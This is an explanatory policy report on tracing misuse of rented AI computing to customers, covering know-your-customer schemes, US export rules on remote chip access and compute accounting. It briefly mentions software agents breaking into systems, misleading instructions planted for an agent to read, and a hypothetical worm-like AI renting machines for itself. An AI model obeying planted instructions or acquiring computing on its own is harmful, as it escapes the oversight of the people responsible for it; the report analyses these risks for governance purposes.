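# Tracing misuse of cloud AI computing to customers, and where the tracing fails

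## How rented AI computing works and what it means to attribute misuse

Cloud computing is the business of renting out computers over a network, and most large-scale work in artificial intelligence depends on it. Training an advanced AI model takes thousands or tens of thousands of specialised chips in one place, usually GPUs (graphics processing units). Few organisations can afford to build such a facility, so most rent time in someone else's. A compute provider is a company that owns or runs data centre machines and lets others use them. It bills its customers, so it has a name, a means of payment and a record of use for each one. Compute providers include the large clouds, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and smaller firms that rent out little except GPUs.

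Many policy proposals start from that billing record. If someone uses rented machines to break into a hospital's network or to train a model illegally, the provider ought to be able to say who it was. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers can stand between AI companies and regulators, much as banks do in policing money laundering. It gives attribution after an incident as one reason for providers to keep good records. Attribution means linking a harmful act to a computing job, then to an account, then to the customer behind the account, and finally to the party responsible. How many of these links a provider can trace depends on how many parties stand between the machine and the harm, and on which of them the provider can see.

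### From the chip to the act

The data centre operator is closest to the chip. It supplies the building, power, cooling and physical security, and may know nothing about the people using the machines. The cloud company opens customer accounts, runs the software that divides the machines among customers, and logs use. The largest firms do both jobs, while a small GPU rental firm may keep its machines in someone else's building. There may also be a reseller, which buys computing or model access from a provider and sells it to its own customers. The provider then has a record of the reseller, but perhaps not of the reseller's customers.

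The account holder comes next. This is the person or company whose name is on the account and the bill. It is often a business with hundreds of staff, or a software company whose product passes its own users' requests to an AI model, so the individual user is one step further removed. The user may not be the one acting either, because many people now hand a goal to a software agent, a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out its own steps. The agent sends its requests with the account's credential (a password, key or token that proves to the provider that a request comes from a given account), possibly with nobody watching.

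One company can hold several of these positions. Some AI firms run their own data centres or have close ties to a large cloud, and Heim and colleagues argue that such a firm should not escape oversight by describing its computing as internal use. Attribution is harder when each layer belongs to a different company, perhaps in a different country, and each company holds only part of the record.

It also matters whether the customer rents machines or uses a hosted model. A customer who rents machines gets the use of chips for a number of hours, installs its own software and can run almost anything, including a model downloaded from the internet. A customer of a hosted model sends questions over the network to a model running on the provider's machines and receives answers. The proposals of Heim and colleagues concern machine rental. Their definition of a compute provider excludes ready-made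 hosted models, though they note that the same measures could help if governments wanted to regulate those services. Most people who use AI never rent a machine, so the proposals leave out a good deal of misuse.

Providers see very different things in the two businesses. Heim and colleagues, drawing on privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers, report that companies renting out machines already collect customers' names, billing addresses, card details and the network addresses they log in from. The companies also know which hardware each customer asked for and for how many hours. They measure power draw and the traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip is. By design, they normally cannot inspect the customer's code and data. A customer can fake much of the identity information, but the hardware and hours are difficult or impossible to falsify, so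 the provider has stronger evidence of how much computing was used than of who used it.

With a hosted model, the provider sees much more. Whoever operates the model handles the customer's questions and the replies in a form that can be logged and searched. How long the operator keeps them depends on the contract and the settings. An AI company can also rent machines from a cloud provider and sell access to its own model from there. The AI company can then read the questions, but the cloud provider ordinarily cannot. Confidential computing, a hardware protection that keeps code and data unreadable even to the cloud provider while they are in use, would make the questions harder still for the cloud provider to read.

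### Who guards what

Providers and customers divide the work of security. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon is responsible for everything from the building up to the host operating system and the virtualisation layer, the software that lets several customers share one physical machine. The customer handles the guest operating system (the one running in its rented slice), its updates, the applications on top and the firewall settings. A companion page, AWS's *Shared responsibility*, calls the provider's part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud. Heim and colleagues add staff training and employee permissions to the customer's duties. Many providers offer tools for these jobs, often free, but the customer has to use them.

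The division of security responsibilities between provider and customer depends on the service. A customer who only queries a hosted model has no operating system to patch and is responsible only for its own application, staff and credentials.

The customer holds the credentials in either case, so a leaked credential can lead to misattribution. Suppose an employee pastes a key into public code and a stranger copies it. The provider's systems will accept the key from the stranger, and the logs will record the stranger's work under the customer's name, even though those systems are working correctly. Heim and colleagues think that a careful customer with a careful provider is probably safe from most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not from well-funded expert groups such as those backed by states. Such groups may also target the provider's own records.

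### Four kinds of misuse

People mean at least four different things by "misuse of AI computing," and how useful it is to know the customer's name depends on which one they mean.

The most familiar kind of misuse is crime or intrusion with help from a hosted model. Someone gets the model to write a fraudulent email, look for a weakness in a company's network, or carry out part of a break-in as an agent. The harm happens on the victim's systems, and the rented computing is only a tool. This kind of misuse can be hard to identify, because a tester whom a company has hired to probe its defences types much the same requests as an intruder would. The difference is the company's permission, which the text of a request cannot prove.

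Use by a barred party is misuse because of who the customer is, whatever it computes. The party may be on a sanctions list, or may come from a country to which exporters cannot freely ship advanced chips. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, extended those controls to rented computing. Its stated aim was to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions by computing remotely in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US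 arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed, equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Such a rental can breach this rule even if the customer is training an ordinary commercial model. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals of this kind contestable. Data centres that already had such customers above the threshold got 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions, so an arrangement that looked like ordinary trade in October 2026 could lead to a data centre losing its supply of chips a few months later.

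Whether a training run breaks a rule depends even more on the date. Heim and colleagues' main example is Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report very large training runs to the US government and set separate requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so an unreported run that would have breached it one month could be allowed the next. Someone who sees the reporting duty as paperwork will hesitate to call even a breach misuse.

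Theft of computing is the least disputed of the four kinds of misuse. Someone runs jobs on an account that another person pays for. The account holder is the victim, so assuming that the person named on the bill is the culprit blames the wrong person. Some cases are still open to minor dispute. An employee who uses the firm's GPUs over a weekend to train a model for a private project may be committing theft or only breaking the rules in the staff handbook. Theft also enables the other kinds of misuse, since a criminal who wants a hosted model's help has good reason to use someone else's API key.

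### The four links

An investigator has to make four connections to trace a harmful act to someone accountable for it, and each can fail separately.

Investigators must trace the act to a workload, meaning a particular computing job. This is easiest when an attack comes straight from a rented machine. The victim's logs show a network address and a time, and the provider that owns the address looks up which machine was using it then. Misuse of a hosted model leaves no such record with the victim. A fraudulent email, for example, does not carry the address of the model that wrote it, so the provider has to search its logs for matching text or wait until the police seize a laptop with the conversation on it. When the act is forbidden training, outsiders may see only a finished model, and the provider has to infer the job from the number of chips used, the hours they ran, and signals such as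 power draw.

Attributing misuse requires linking the workload to an account. Providers do this better than any other part of attribution, because they need the same link to bill customers. The link is reliable as long as the logs still exist and nobody has tampered with them.

Next, the account must lead to the real customer, meaning the person or firm that was using it. False identity documents and stolen keys both break this link but leave the previous one intact, so a provider can be certain which account was used and still be wrong about who used it. Identity checks at sign-up address false documents but do much less about a key stolen a year later.

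The last step is to trace the misuse from the customer to the party responsible. The customer may be a shell company whose beneficial owner (the person or entity that ultimately owns or controls it) is somewhere else. It may also be a reseller serving its own clients, an employer with one bad employee, or a contractor working for a government.

### Machine, person and sponsor

Scholars of cyber attacks described these gaps well before anyone proposed regulating rented GPUs. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) separates three answers to the question of who did it: a machine, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's invented example, the target is a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The hostile traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84, but George has taken it over from a keyboard in Greece.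 George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in the Russian security service, who complained about something going on at the San Francisco site.

Forensic work can identify Karen's computer and, with luck, the one in Greece. It cannot show that George was using that second computer, because someone may have stolen his login. Lin compares this to a car that has killed a pedestrian: the registration identifies the owner but not the driver. One could argue that the gang, Russia, China or even Greece is responsible. In Lin's view, technical evidence cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on what "responsible" ought to mean. If the computer in Arkansas were a cloud account, Karen would be the account holder whose key was stolen.

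One point in favour of the proposals is that misuse may be easier to trace in the cloud than in Karen's living room. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) notes that attackers can hijack, rent or own machines, and that renting may give investigators access to registration details and logs at the service provider. But it also finds that uncertainty tends to grow as an investigation moves from technical questions to political ones. The files on a computer can show how an intruder got in, but investigators have to form and test hypotheses about why he did it and for whom. Rid and Buchanan therefore treat attribution as a matter of degree, rather than treating a case as simply solved or unsolved.

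They also stress what intelligence officers call aperture, the range of sources an investigator can draw on. In 1998 US officials discovered a long series of intrusions into military, research and university networks, which they named Moonlight Maze. Investigators tied the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after they combined the computer evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead photographs of suspect buildings. A compute provider has only its logs and customer files, which is a narrow range of sources, especially for the last link.

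Investigators do not always have to make the connections in order. In 2013 the security company Mandiant attributed years of espionage to a unit of the Chinese army with high confidence, though, according to Lin, it could not establish the individual hackers' real names with any certainty. A researcher at CrowdStrike, another security company, identified a person first. According to Rid and Buchanan, he started from the online handle "cpyy" and used registration data to connect it to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album then led the researcher to the headquarters of a different army unit in Shanghai. Cloud providers keep this kind of registration data, but here it gave only a name, and the researcher needed the photos Chen had carelessly put online to identify his employer.

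Software agents make the middle answer harder to give. Lin allowed in 2016 that the perpetrator might be a program running on its own, and the abstract of the journal version of *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes the perpetrator as "often" a human being, which also leaves open that possibility. If an agent breaks into a system while pursuing a goal its user set the evening before, nobody pressed the keys as George did. The logs may record every step and the user's instruction, but they do not establish how much of the blame belongs to the user, the company that built the agent, or any stranger who planted a misleading instruction where the agent would read it.

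### A chain in numbers

An invented case shows how uncertainty accumulates. A company finds a malicious script on its server. It matches, almost line for line, an answer that a hosted model gave eleven minutes earlier to a request from a small web design firm's account. The probabilities below are also invented, and each assumes that the links above it hold.

| Link | What has to be true | Invented probability | Chance that every link so far holds |
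|---|---|---|---|
| Act to workload | The script came from that exchange with the model | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Workload to account | The request used the design firm's account | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Account to real customer | The firm was using its own account, and no thief had the key | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Customer to party responsible | The firm acted for itself, and no client or rogue employee was behind it | 0.7 | 0.53 |

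Each of the four links seems fairly reliable on its own, but multiplying them gives a probability only slightly above one half. Better evidence about the customer would raise that probability more than better provider records would. If the provider's records were perfect, so that the first two figures became 1, the result would rise only to 0.56. If better evidence about the customer raised the last two figures to 0.9 each, the result would rise to 0.76.

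The 0.53 figure is the chance that this particular chain is sound. The chance that the firm is responsible may be somewhat higher, because it could be guilty by another route even if one link were false. A more serious problem is that nobody has measured figures like these for real cases. Rid and Buchanan warn that formal models of cyber conflict can make guesswork look precise, as this one could. The calculation is useful for showing which link limits the result, but nobody should present 0.53 to a judge.

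### How much proof is enough

Lin's general rule is that a more severe response needs more confidence in the attribution. He adds that different responses also need different kinds of attribution, as the invented case shows.

A provider can suspend an account under its own terms of service, without going to court. Heim and colleagues report that cutting off accounts is easy and already common. A provider can also take a milder step, such as stopping one job or reducing the customer's share of the machines while it investigates. The first two links are enough for these steps. The administrator in San Francisco can block Karen's computer whether or not Karen is to blame, and the provider can shut off the design firm's key on the basis of the 0.94. If a thief had the key, suspension still stops him, though an innocent firm loses its service for a while. Reporting the customer to the authorities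 is more serious. For software that guesses what kind of job a customer is running, Heim and colleagues caution that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator.

A victim who sues needs a named defendant. American civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, which people usually take to mean more likely than not. At 0.53, the victim's case against the design firm would barely meet that standard. Had the third figure also been 0.7, the product would have dropped to 0.46, even though each link would still have been more likely than not. The victim might do better by claiming that the firm was careless with its key, because that claim would hold even if a thief had used the key. A criminal prosecution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt against a particular person, and the evidence in the example falls far short of that.

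Sanctions can lawfully rest on weaker proof than a lawsuit, even though they depend most heavily on the last link, where the provider knows least. Punishing a foreign state or its agents is a national security decision, and Lin describes the standard for such decisions as reasonableness in light of everything known. Officials may act on assessments in which their own analysts have only low or moderate confidence, and they may use improperly gathered evidence. The limit on sanctions is political. When the US government blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, critics objected that the public evidence would not have stood up in court. Lin thinks this was the wrong test, but he still expects governments to face growing pressure to publish their proof.

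The November 2026 rule on remote access falls between these cases because it depends on what the exporter knew. US export regulations treat being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, so a company cannot plead ignorance merely because it was not certain about a customer's parent company.

These responses also allow different amounts of time for attribution. Lin writes that it is hard to attribute an attack both quickly and with high confidence, and a serious case can take weeks or months. A government weighing sanctions can often wait that long. A provider watching an attack in progress has minutes, and will usually know which account is involved but have no good way to tell who is behind it.

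## The case for checking who the customer is

Tracing misuse to a customer is easier if the provider has already identified its customers. Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a provider verifies who a customer is, and who owns or controls it, before giving it access to any machines, and then keeps that information up to date. Banks have done this for decades. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government extend the practice to AI computing. They pointed out that American cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

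### Why rented computing suits identity checks

The proposal is attractive partly because the checks would cover so few parties. Few companies can supply enough computing to train a frontier model, which Egan and Heim define as a highly capable general model that could have dangerous abilities. Most of those companies are American. Few customers would need checking either, if the threshold were high enough. Egan and Heim would base the threshold on the total number of operations a customer uses, which a provider can calculate from the chip-hours it bills.

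In December 2023, Heim and Egan (2023) sent the Commerce Department a formal comment, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, which backed a starting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They said existing models fell below that figure and the next generation would exceed it. The scheme would therefore have covered almost nobody at first, and it would not have affected a student renting one GPU for a weekend.

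Rental also gives a government control that it loses when a chip leaves the country. Once an exporter has shipped a chip, officials have little way to see who uses it or for what, and they cannot switch it off. A few advanced chips in China would add little to what Chinese companies already have, but a buyer can secretly combine small lots into a large cluster. With rental, the provider knows how much computing each customer uses and can stop the service the same day.

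Because access is so easy to cut off, Heim and Egan thought the United States could let most Chinese customers keep it for the time being. They would have barred only companies on a government blacklist, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters may not freely supply, and only from computing above the threshold. Wider bans could wait until the next generation of models turned out to be dangerous. They thought a blanket ban would drive Chinese customers to Chinese chips or to clouds in less regulated countries, and American officials would then see less of what those customers were doing.

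Cutting off a customer helps only while the customer still needs the provider's machines. A training job produces a file of weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and the customer can download it. Closing the account after that does not get the file back, just as a new export rule does not get back a chip that has already shipped. The provider therefore has to know who the customer is before the job finishes, and preferably before it starts, which is a good reason to check at sign-up.

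Egan and Heim also expect that officials would learn which companies are training the largest models and could see whether those companies were keeping their voluntary safety promises. In a footnote, they add that an AI system that spread like a computer worm and tried to rent machines for itself would have trouble passing a check that it was a legal entity.

But the scheme is narrow. The 2023 paper does not address the computing that developers use to run models after training, and a high threshold intentionally excludes small customers. The checks could help considerably against barred companies and unreported training runs, but they would do very little to stop a fraudster who asks a hosted model for help with an email.

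### A check, step by step

A provider would check a customer much as a bank checks a business that wants to open an account. Suppose Pelican Proteins, a fictional company in Singapore, asks to rent 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips from a provider for 90 days to train a model of protein structures.

The provider first asks for Pelican's registration papers and the passport of the director who will sign the contract. It looks the company up in Singapore's public register, because anyone can doctor a scan. These checks establish that the company exists and that the director may act for it. The provider also records the network addresses from which Pelican's staff log in.

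Payment is a second source of evidence. A transfer from a company bank account is reassuring because the bank has presumably checked the account holder, whereas a prepaid card offers no such assurance. If a trading firm in a third country offers to pay Pelican's bill, the provider should find out why before it accepts.

Then the provider looks for the beneficial owner. The register lists two founders with 20% each and a holding company with 60%. One investor owns half of the holding company, so she indirectly owns 30% of Pelican (0.6 × 0.5). US bank rules have used a 25% threshold, under which the provider would have to identify her. If she owned only 40% of the holding company, her share would be 24% and she would fall below the threshold, even if she chose the directors and approved the budget. Bank rules therefore also require identifying someone who controls the company, whatever that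 person owns. A chain of shell companies can still hide both the owners and the person in control.

The provider uses these facts to assign a risk tier. It compares the names with sanctions lists and considers the country, the company's age and whether the order makes sense for the business. Pelican's order of 4.3 million chip-hours will cost millions of dollars, which is plausible for a company that has just raised money from well-known investors. But if Pelican is nine months old, with five employees and no visible funding, someone else may be the real customer.

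The provider makes enhanced checks on customers whose usage exceeds a threshold. It might ask for audited accounts, interview the directors and require a list of anyone else who will use the machines. Pelican's job would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, a realistic rate for training. That is 6% of the threshold that Heim and Egan backed, so their scheme would leave this order to the provider's ordinary judgement. Pelican would need about 32,500 chips to reach the threshold in 90 days.

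After the contract starts, the provider repeats the ownership check from time to time and compares actual use with the order. It also has to consider whether Pelican is splitting one large job among several providers to stay under the threshold at each. Heim and Egan suggest that providers share information about customers who come close to the threshold. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, so Heim and Egan propose private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies compare customer lists and learn only which names appear on both. They also suggest that Commerce collect figures every six months on how much computing each region of the world rents below the threshold. A sudden rise in small Chinese rentals, for example, might mean that developers were splitting their jobs.

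The last step is reporting. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the government would publish high-risk profiles, and providers would have to report customers who matched one. Pelican's provider would have to recognise the match, keep the records and pass them on, but it would not have to prove anything against Pelican. Officials would decide whether to investigate or to order the provider to refuse service.

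Nearly all of this effort goes into the last two links of attribution, from the account to the real customer and from the customer to the responsible party. In the invented example of the web design firm, these links had the weak figures, 0.8 and 0.7. A good KYC file would raise both figures but would add no evidence that a particular script came from a particular machine.

### How far the comparison with banking goes

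Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on finance, where most of its parts have a counterpart. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made American banks set up customer identification programmes, and a Treasury rule of 2016 added the 25% ownership test. Banks report cash transactions above $10,000 and file separate reports on anything suspicious. Splitting a deposit to stay below the threshold is a crime called structuring, and they use the same word for splitting a training run.

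Banking also shows that customer checks need to be enforced with penalties. TD Bank had a compliance department and a written programme, but for years it failed to monitor most of its transactions. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to US money-laundering charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion. A compute provider with a KYC policy but no inspector would have even less reason to turn away a large customer.

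Cloud providers would be easier to supervise than banks in one respect, because there are fewer of them. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, and far fewer companies can supply tens of thousands of AI chips. A small team in the Commerce Department, where Egan and Heim would put the scheme, could know all of these companies.

The comparison with banks is weaker on detection. A bank sees the sum, sender and recipient of a transfer, and can learn what laundering looks like from decades of convictions. A provider that rents out machines sees how much computing a customer used, but normally cannot see what it was for. Money laundering is also a crime in all the relevant countries, while most large training runs are legal. A provider could often report only that a customer is big, foreign and hard to explain.

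The computing threshold would also need more attention than the $10,000 limit, which stayed the same for half a century and only became stricter with inflation. A fixed limit on computing loosens over time, because better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations. Egan and Heim call for officials to revise the threshold periodically with the industry's help. That is sensible, but officials would have to keep up with a fast-moving field, and customers could plan around each revision.

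Providers and civil liberties groups also object on grounds of cost and privacy. Heim and Egan reply that counting a customer's computing requires no new information, because the provider already does it for billing. This answers only part of the objections, because checking who the customer is requires new information, such as passports and share registers.

### Why renting did not count as exporting

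American export law developed around things that move. Its rules for shipping a chip or sending a file depend on where the item goes and who receives it. But a company in Shanghai can rent a chip in Malaysia without the chip being moved.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), reports that BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. It also concluded that letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export, as long as the foreigner could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. These opinions still stood when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so Chinese companies that could not buy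 the chips could legally rent them.

The first attempt to make providers identify their customers was aimed at foreign hackers, not at AI or China's supply of chips. These hackers rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators caught up. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American companies that rent out servers to verify the identity of foreign account holders and record how they paid and which network addresses they logged in from. Such rules would strengthen the link between an account and the real customer.

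President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied the idea to AI. As Heim and Egan describe it, Commerce was to propose that American providers report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could help in malicious cyber activity, with an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The reports would have tied a workload to a named customer during training. The order also called for foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their own customers. This matters for the last link, where the provider may have only the reseller's name. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended that mandate but left his own 2021 order in place.

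Commerce had meanwhile combined the two orders in one proposed rule, published in January 2024. Providers would have had to write a customer identification programme, certify it to Commerce every year and make sure their foreign resellers had one too. They would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, means and source of payment, contact details and network addresses, and identified any beneficial owners. They would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's large training run. Commerce could also have restricted accounts from a particular country or person, or excused a provider that ran a good programme against abuse.

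Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal set no usage threshold for identity checks, so they covered someone renting a single small server, which is all that many intruders need. Because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking, it would have had to ask every customer some questions, Americans included. That made the proposal more useful against ordinary crime and much more burdensome. The comment period closed at the end of April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version since.

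A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to remote access. Commerce could then require a licence for a foreigner to use a controlled chip over a network, even though the chip itself did not move. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would leave Commerce to decide how to use this power, so its effect on attribution would depend on the regulations that followed. A licence requirement that depended on who the remote user was would give providers a strong reason to establish who the real customer is. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026), dated 17 November 2026, mentions a bill still pending in the Senate, apparently this one.

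### The remote access rule of November 2026

By then Commerce had acted without the bill. Its interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

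The rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending chips to a data centre with large Chinese or other restricted customers, but it does not declare that renting chips is exporting them. Wiley reads this as narrowing the old opinions considerably without completely overturning them. The rule seems to leave out data centres in the United States. A chip that goes from an American seller to a data centre in Virginia has not left the country, so a Chinese company that rents it there appears to fall outside the new licence requirement. The 2024 proposal would have covered that rental.

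Under US export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and it is also inferred when someone deliberately avoids the facts. Until now an honest exporter could still do fairly little, because general guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says exporters need not check what a customer tells them unless there are warning signs or a specific legal requirement. The new rule adds such a requirement. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the countries concerned. A provider that asks and receives a good forgery is in a much better position than one that never asks, which will find it hard to plead ignorance.

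For rentals, the November rule applies a test based on the customer's ultimate parent company, not just the company that signs the contract. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, traces this test to a November 2023 control on shipping chips to companies with Chinese parents, which BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance. After that guidance, the client note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) advised exporters to analyse who ultimately owned their customers.

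Whether Pelican Proteins counts as Chinese for this purpose depends on the holding company with the 60% stake. If that company is the top company in the group and has its headquarters in Shenzhen, Pelican counts as Chinese, regardless of its Singapore papers. If the holding company is a Singapore business half owned by a Shenzhen fund, the answer is less clear, because the fund may not be a parent. Due diligence is still supposed to find the fund's stake, and the provider would want a lawyer's opinion before signing. The rule does more to link the customer to the party responsible than any earlier American measure on cloud computing.

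#### The threshold in chips

The rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The measure comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which tightened the chip restrictions of the year before. It starts from the multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI arithmetic, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula is

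TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions) × (bit length)

The factor of 2 is there because engineers usually count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 can perform about 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,830. Dividing 12 million by that gives roughly 760 chips. Nvidia's published speeds give these figures for three generations of chip:

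| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit multiply-accumulates per second | TPP | Chips that reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 156 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 | 494.7 | about 15,830 | about 760 |
| B200 | 1,125 | 36,000 | about 330 |

Pelican's 2,000 H100s come to nearly 32 million TPP, more than two and a half times the limit. Yet the computing it ordered was only 6% of the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's executive order. The results differ because TPP measures how fast the machines could run, while a count of operations measures how much work they have done. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The November rule therefore applies to customers far smaller than the ones Heim and Egan had in mind. BIS set the lower limit because it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them.

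A provider cannot avoid the threshold by spreading chips across several buildings. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule adds up "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data. If a provider gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Singapore and another 400 at a linked site in Johor, each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, and together they exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves such customers from the rest, and advise the industry to comment on how the rule combines sites. A customer could still rent 400 chips from each of two unrelated companies, and neither would know the total unless they compared customer lists.

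#### Existing customers and later changes

The licence requirement still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it played no part in the original export. A provider therefore has to repeat its ownership checks, since a Singapore customer may come under a Chinese parent company during a contract.

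Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A business that has to buy new chips every few years may fear the threatened export restrictions more than a fine. Suppliers have also begun to put pressure on their customers. Morales reports that Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

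Officials will consider licences case by case, so the rule falls short of the blanket ban that Heim and Egan opposed. But it starts from where a customer is headquartered, whereas they wanted to start from a list of particular companies. Heim and Egan might reply that models have become more dangerous since 2023 and that they always allowed for tighter limits if that happened. Their warning about driving customers elsewhere still applies, and the rule's drafters seem to have expected evasion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because Commerce sees a high risk that chips there will end up with someone else. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports arrive, which Stan says means monthly. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

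In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out when Chinese buyers may receive certain chips under licence. One condition is that the buyer itself runs "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The United States therefore relies on a company in China to identify that company's customers, and American officials will have trouble verifying the results.

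The November rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user, because Commerce does not consider them the same kind of security threat. A Chinese retailer may therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Johor to rank its products, but its provider needs a licence if the retailer uses them to train a chatbot. The provider cannot tell which the retailer is doing from an identity check, even one that identifies all of its owners.

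## The case for monitoring what the machines do

A provider that wants to know whether the retailer in Johor is ranking products or training a chatbot has to look at what the machines do. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to go beyond checking identity and estimate the kind of job a customer is running and the amount of computing it has used. They think providers can do this without reading the customer's code or data.

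Monitoring is most needed for forbidden training, because it has no victim with a reason to complain. Governments have mostly relied on AI companies to report these training runs themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that companies have growing incentives to obscure the results, and compare their own remedy to a selective tax audit. Most customers would never face an inquiry, but a provider could check a customer's description of its work when a regulator had grounds to ask.

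Monitoring can also protect an honest customer. A firm that uses a lot of computing power on several small models can use the provider's figures to show that it did not secretly train one large model.

### Five kinds of data

Heim and colleagues sort the data a provider might use into five kinds. They define a cluster as a group of linked machines that can work on one job, and a node as a single machine in it, which may hold several AI chips. Their account of what providers collect rests partly on six interviews from the winter of 2023–24, so particular companies may have changed their practices since.

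| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, network addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours used | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by changing how the job runs, probably at some cost in speed |
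| Node | How busy each chip is, how fast data moves to and from its memory | Some do | Partly, again probably at some cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, training data, settings of the model | No, by design | The provider has nothing to inspect |

Billing data are the most reliable evidence because the provider allocates the chips itself, but they show only how much computing the customer rented. The customer's code and training data would come closest to showing what it was used for.

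Cluster and node data lie between these extremes. They are physical traces of the job that the provider measures, but the customer chooses the job and so has some influence over them. Most of the technical argument about monitoring is over how much influence the customer has. All of it assumes that the provider's records are sound, which may not be true after an attack on the provider.

### Counting operations

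Heim and colleagues use the term compute accounting for estimating how many operations a customer has used. In its simplest form it is a multiplication:

operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Speed here means the most operations one chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips reach in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and the chips run at 40% utilisation.

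20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵

The customer has stayed under 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked order. The provider can take the number of chips, their speed and the hours from the bill, but it has to assume or measure the utilisation. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, and the customer would have crossed the threshold at any utilisation above 58%. From billing data alone, the provider can therefore establish only that this customer could have trained a reportable model.

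Measurements narrow the range of estimates for how much work a chip has done. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have carried out, and the flow of data to and from a chip's memory gives another estimate. Power draw is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

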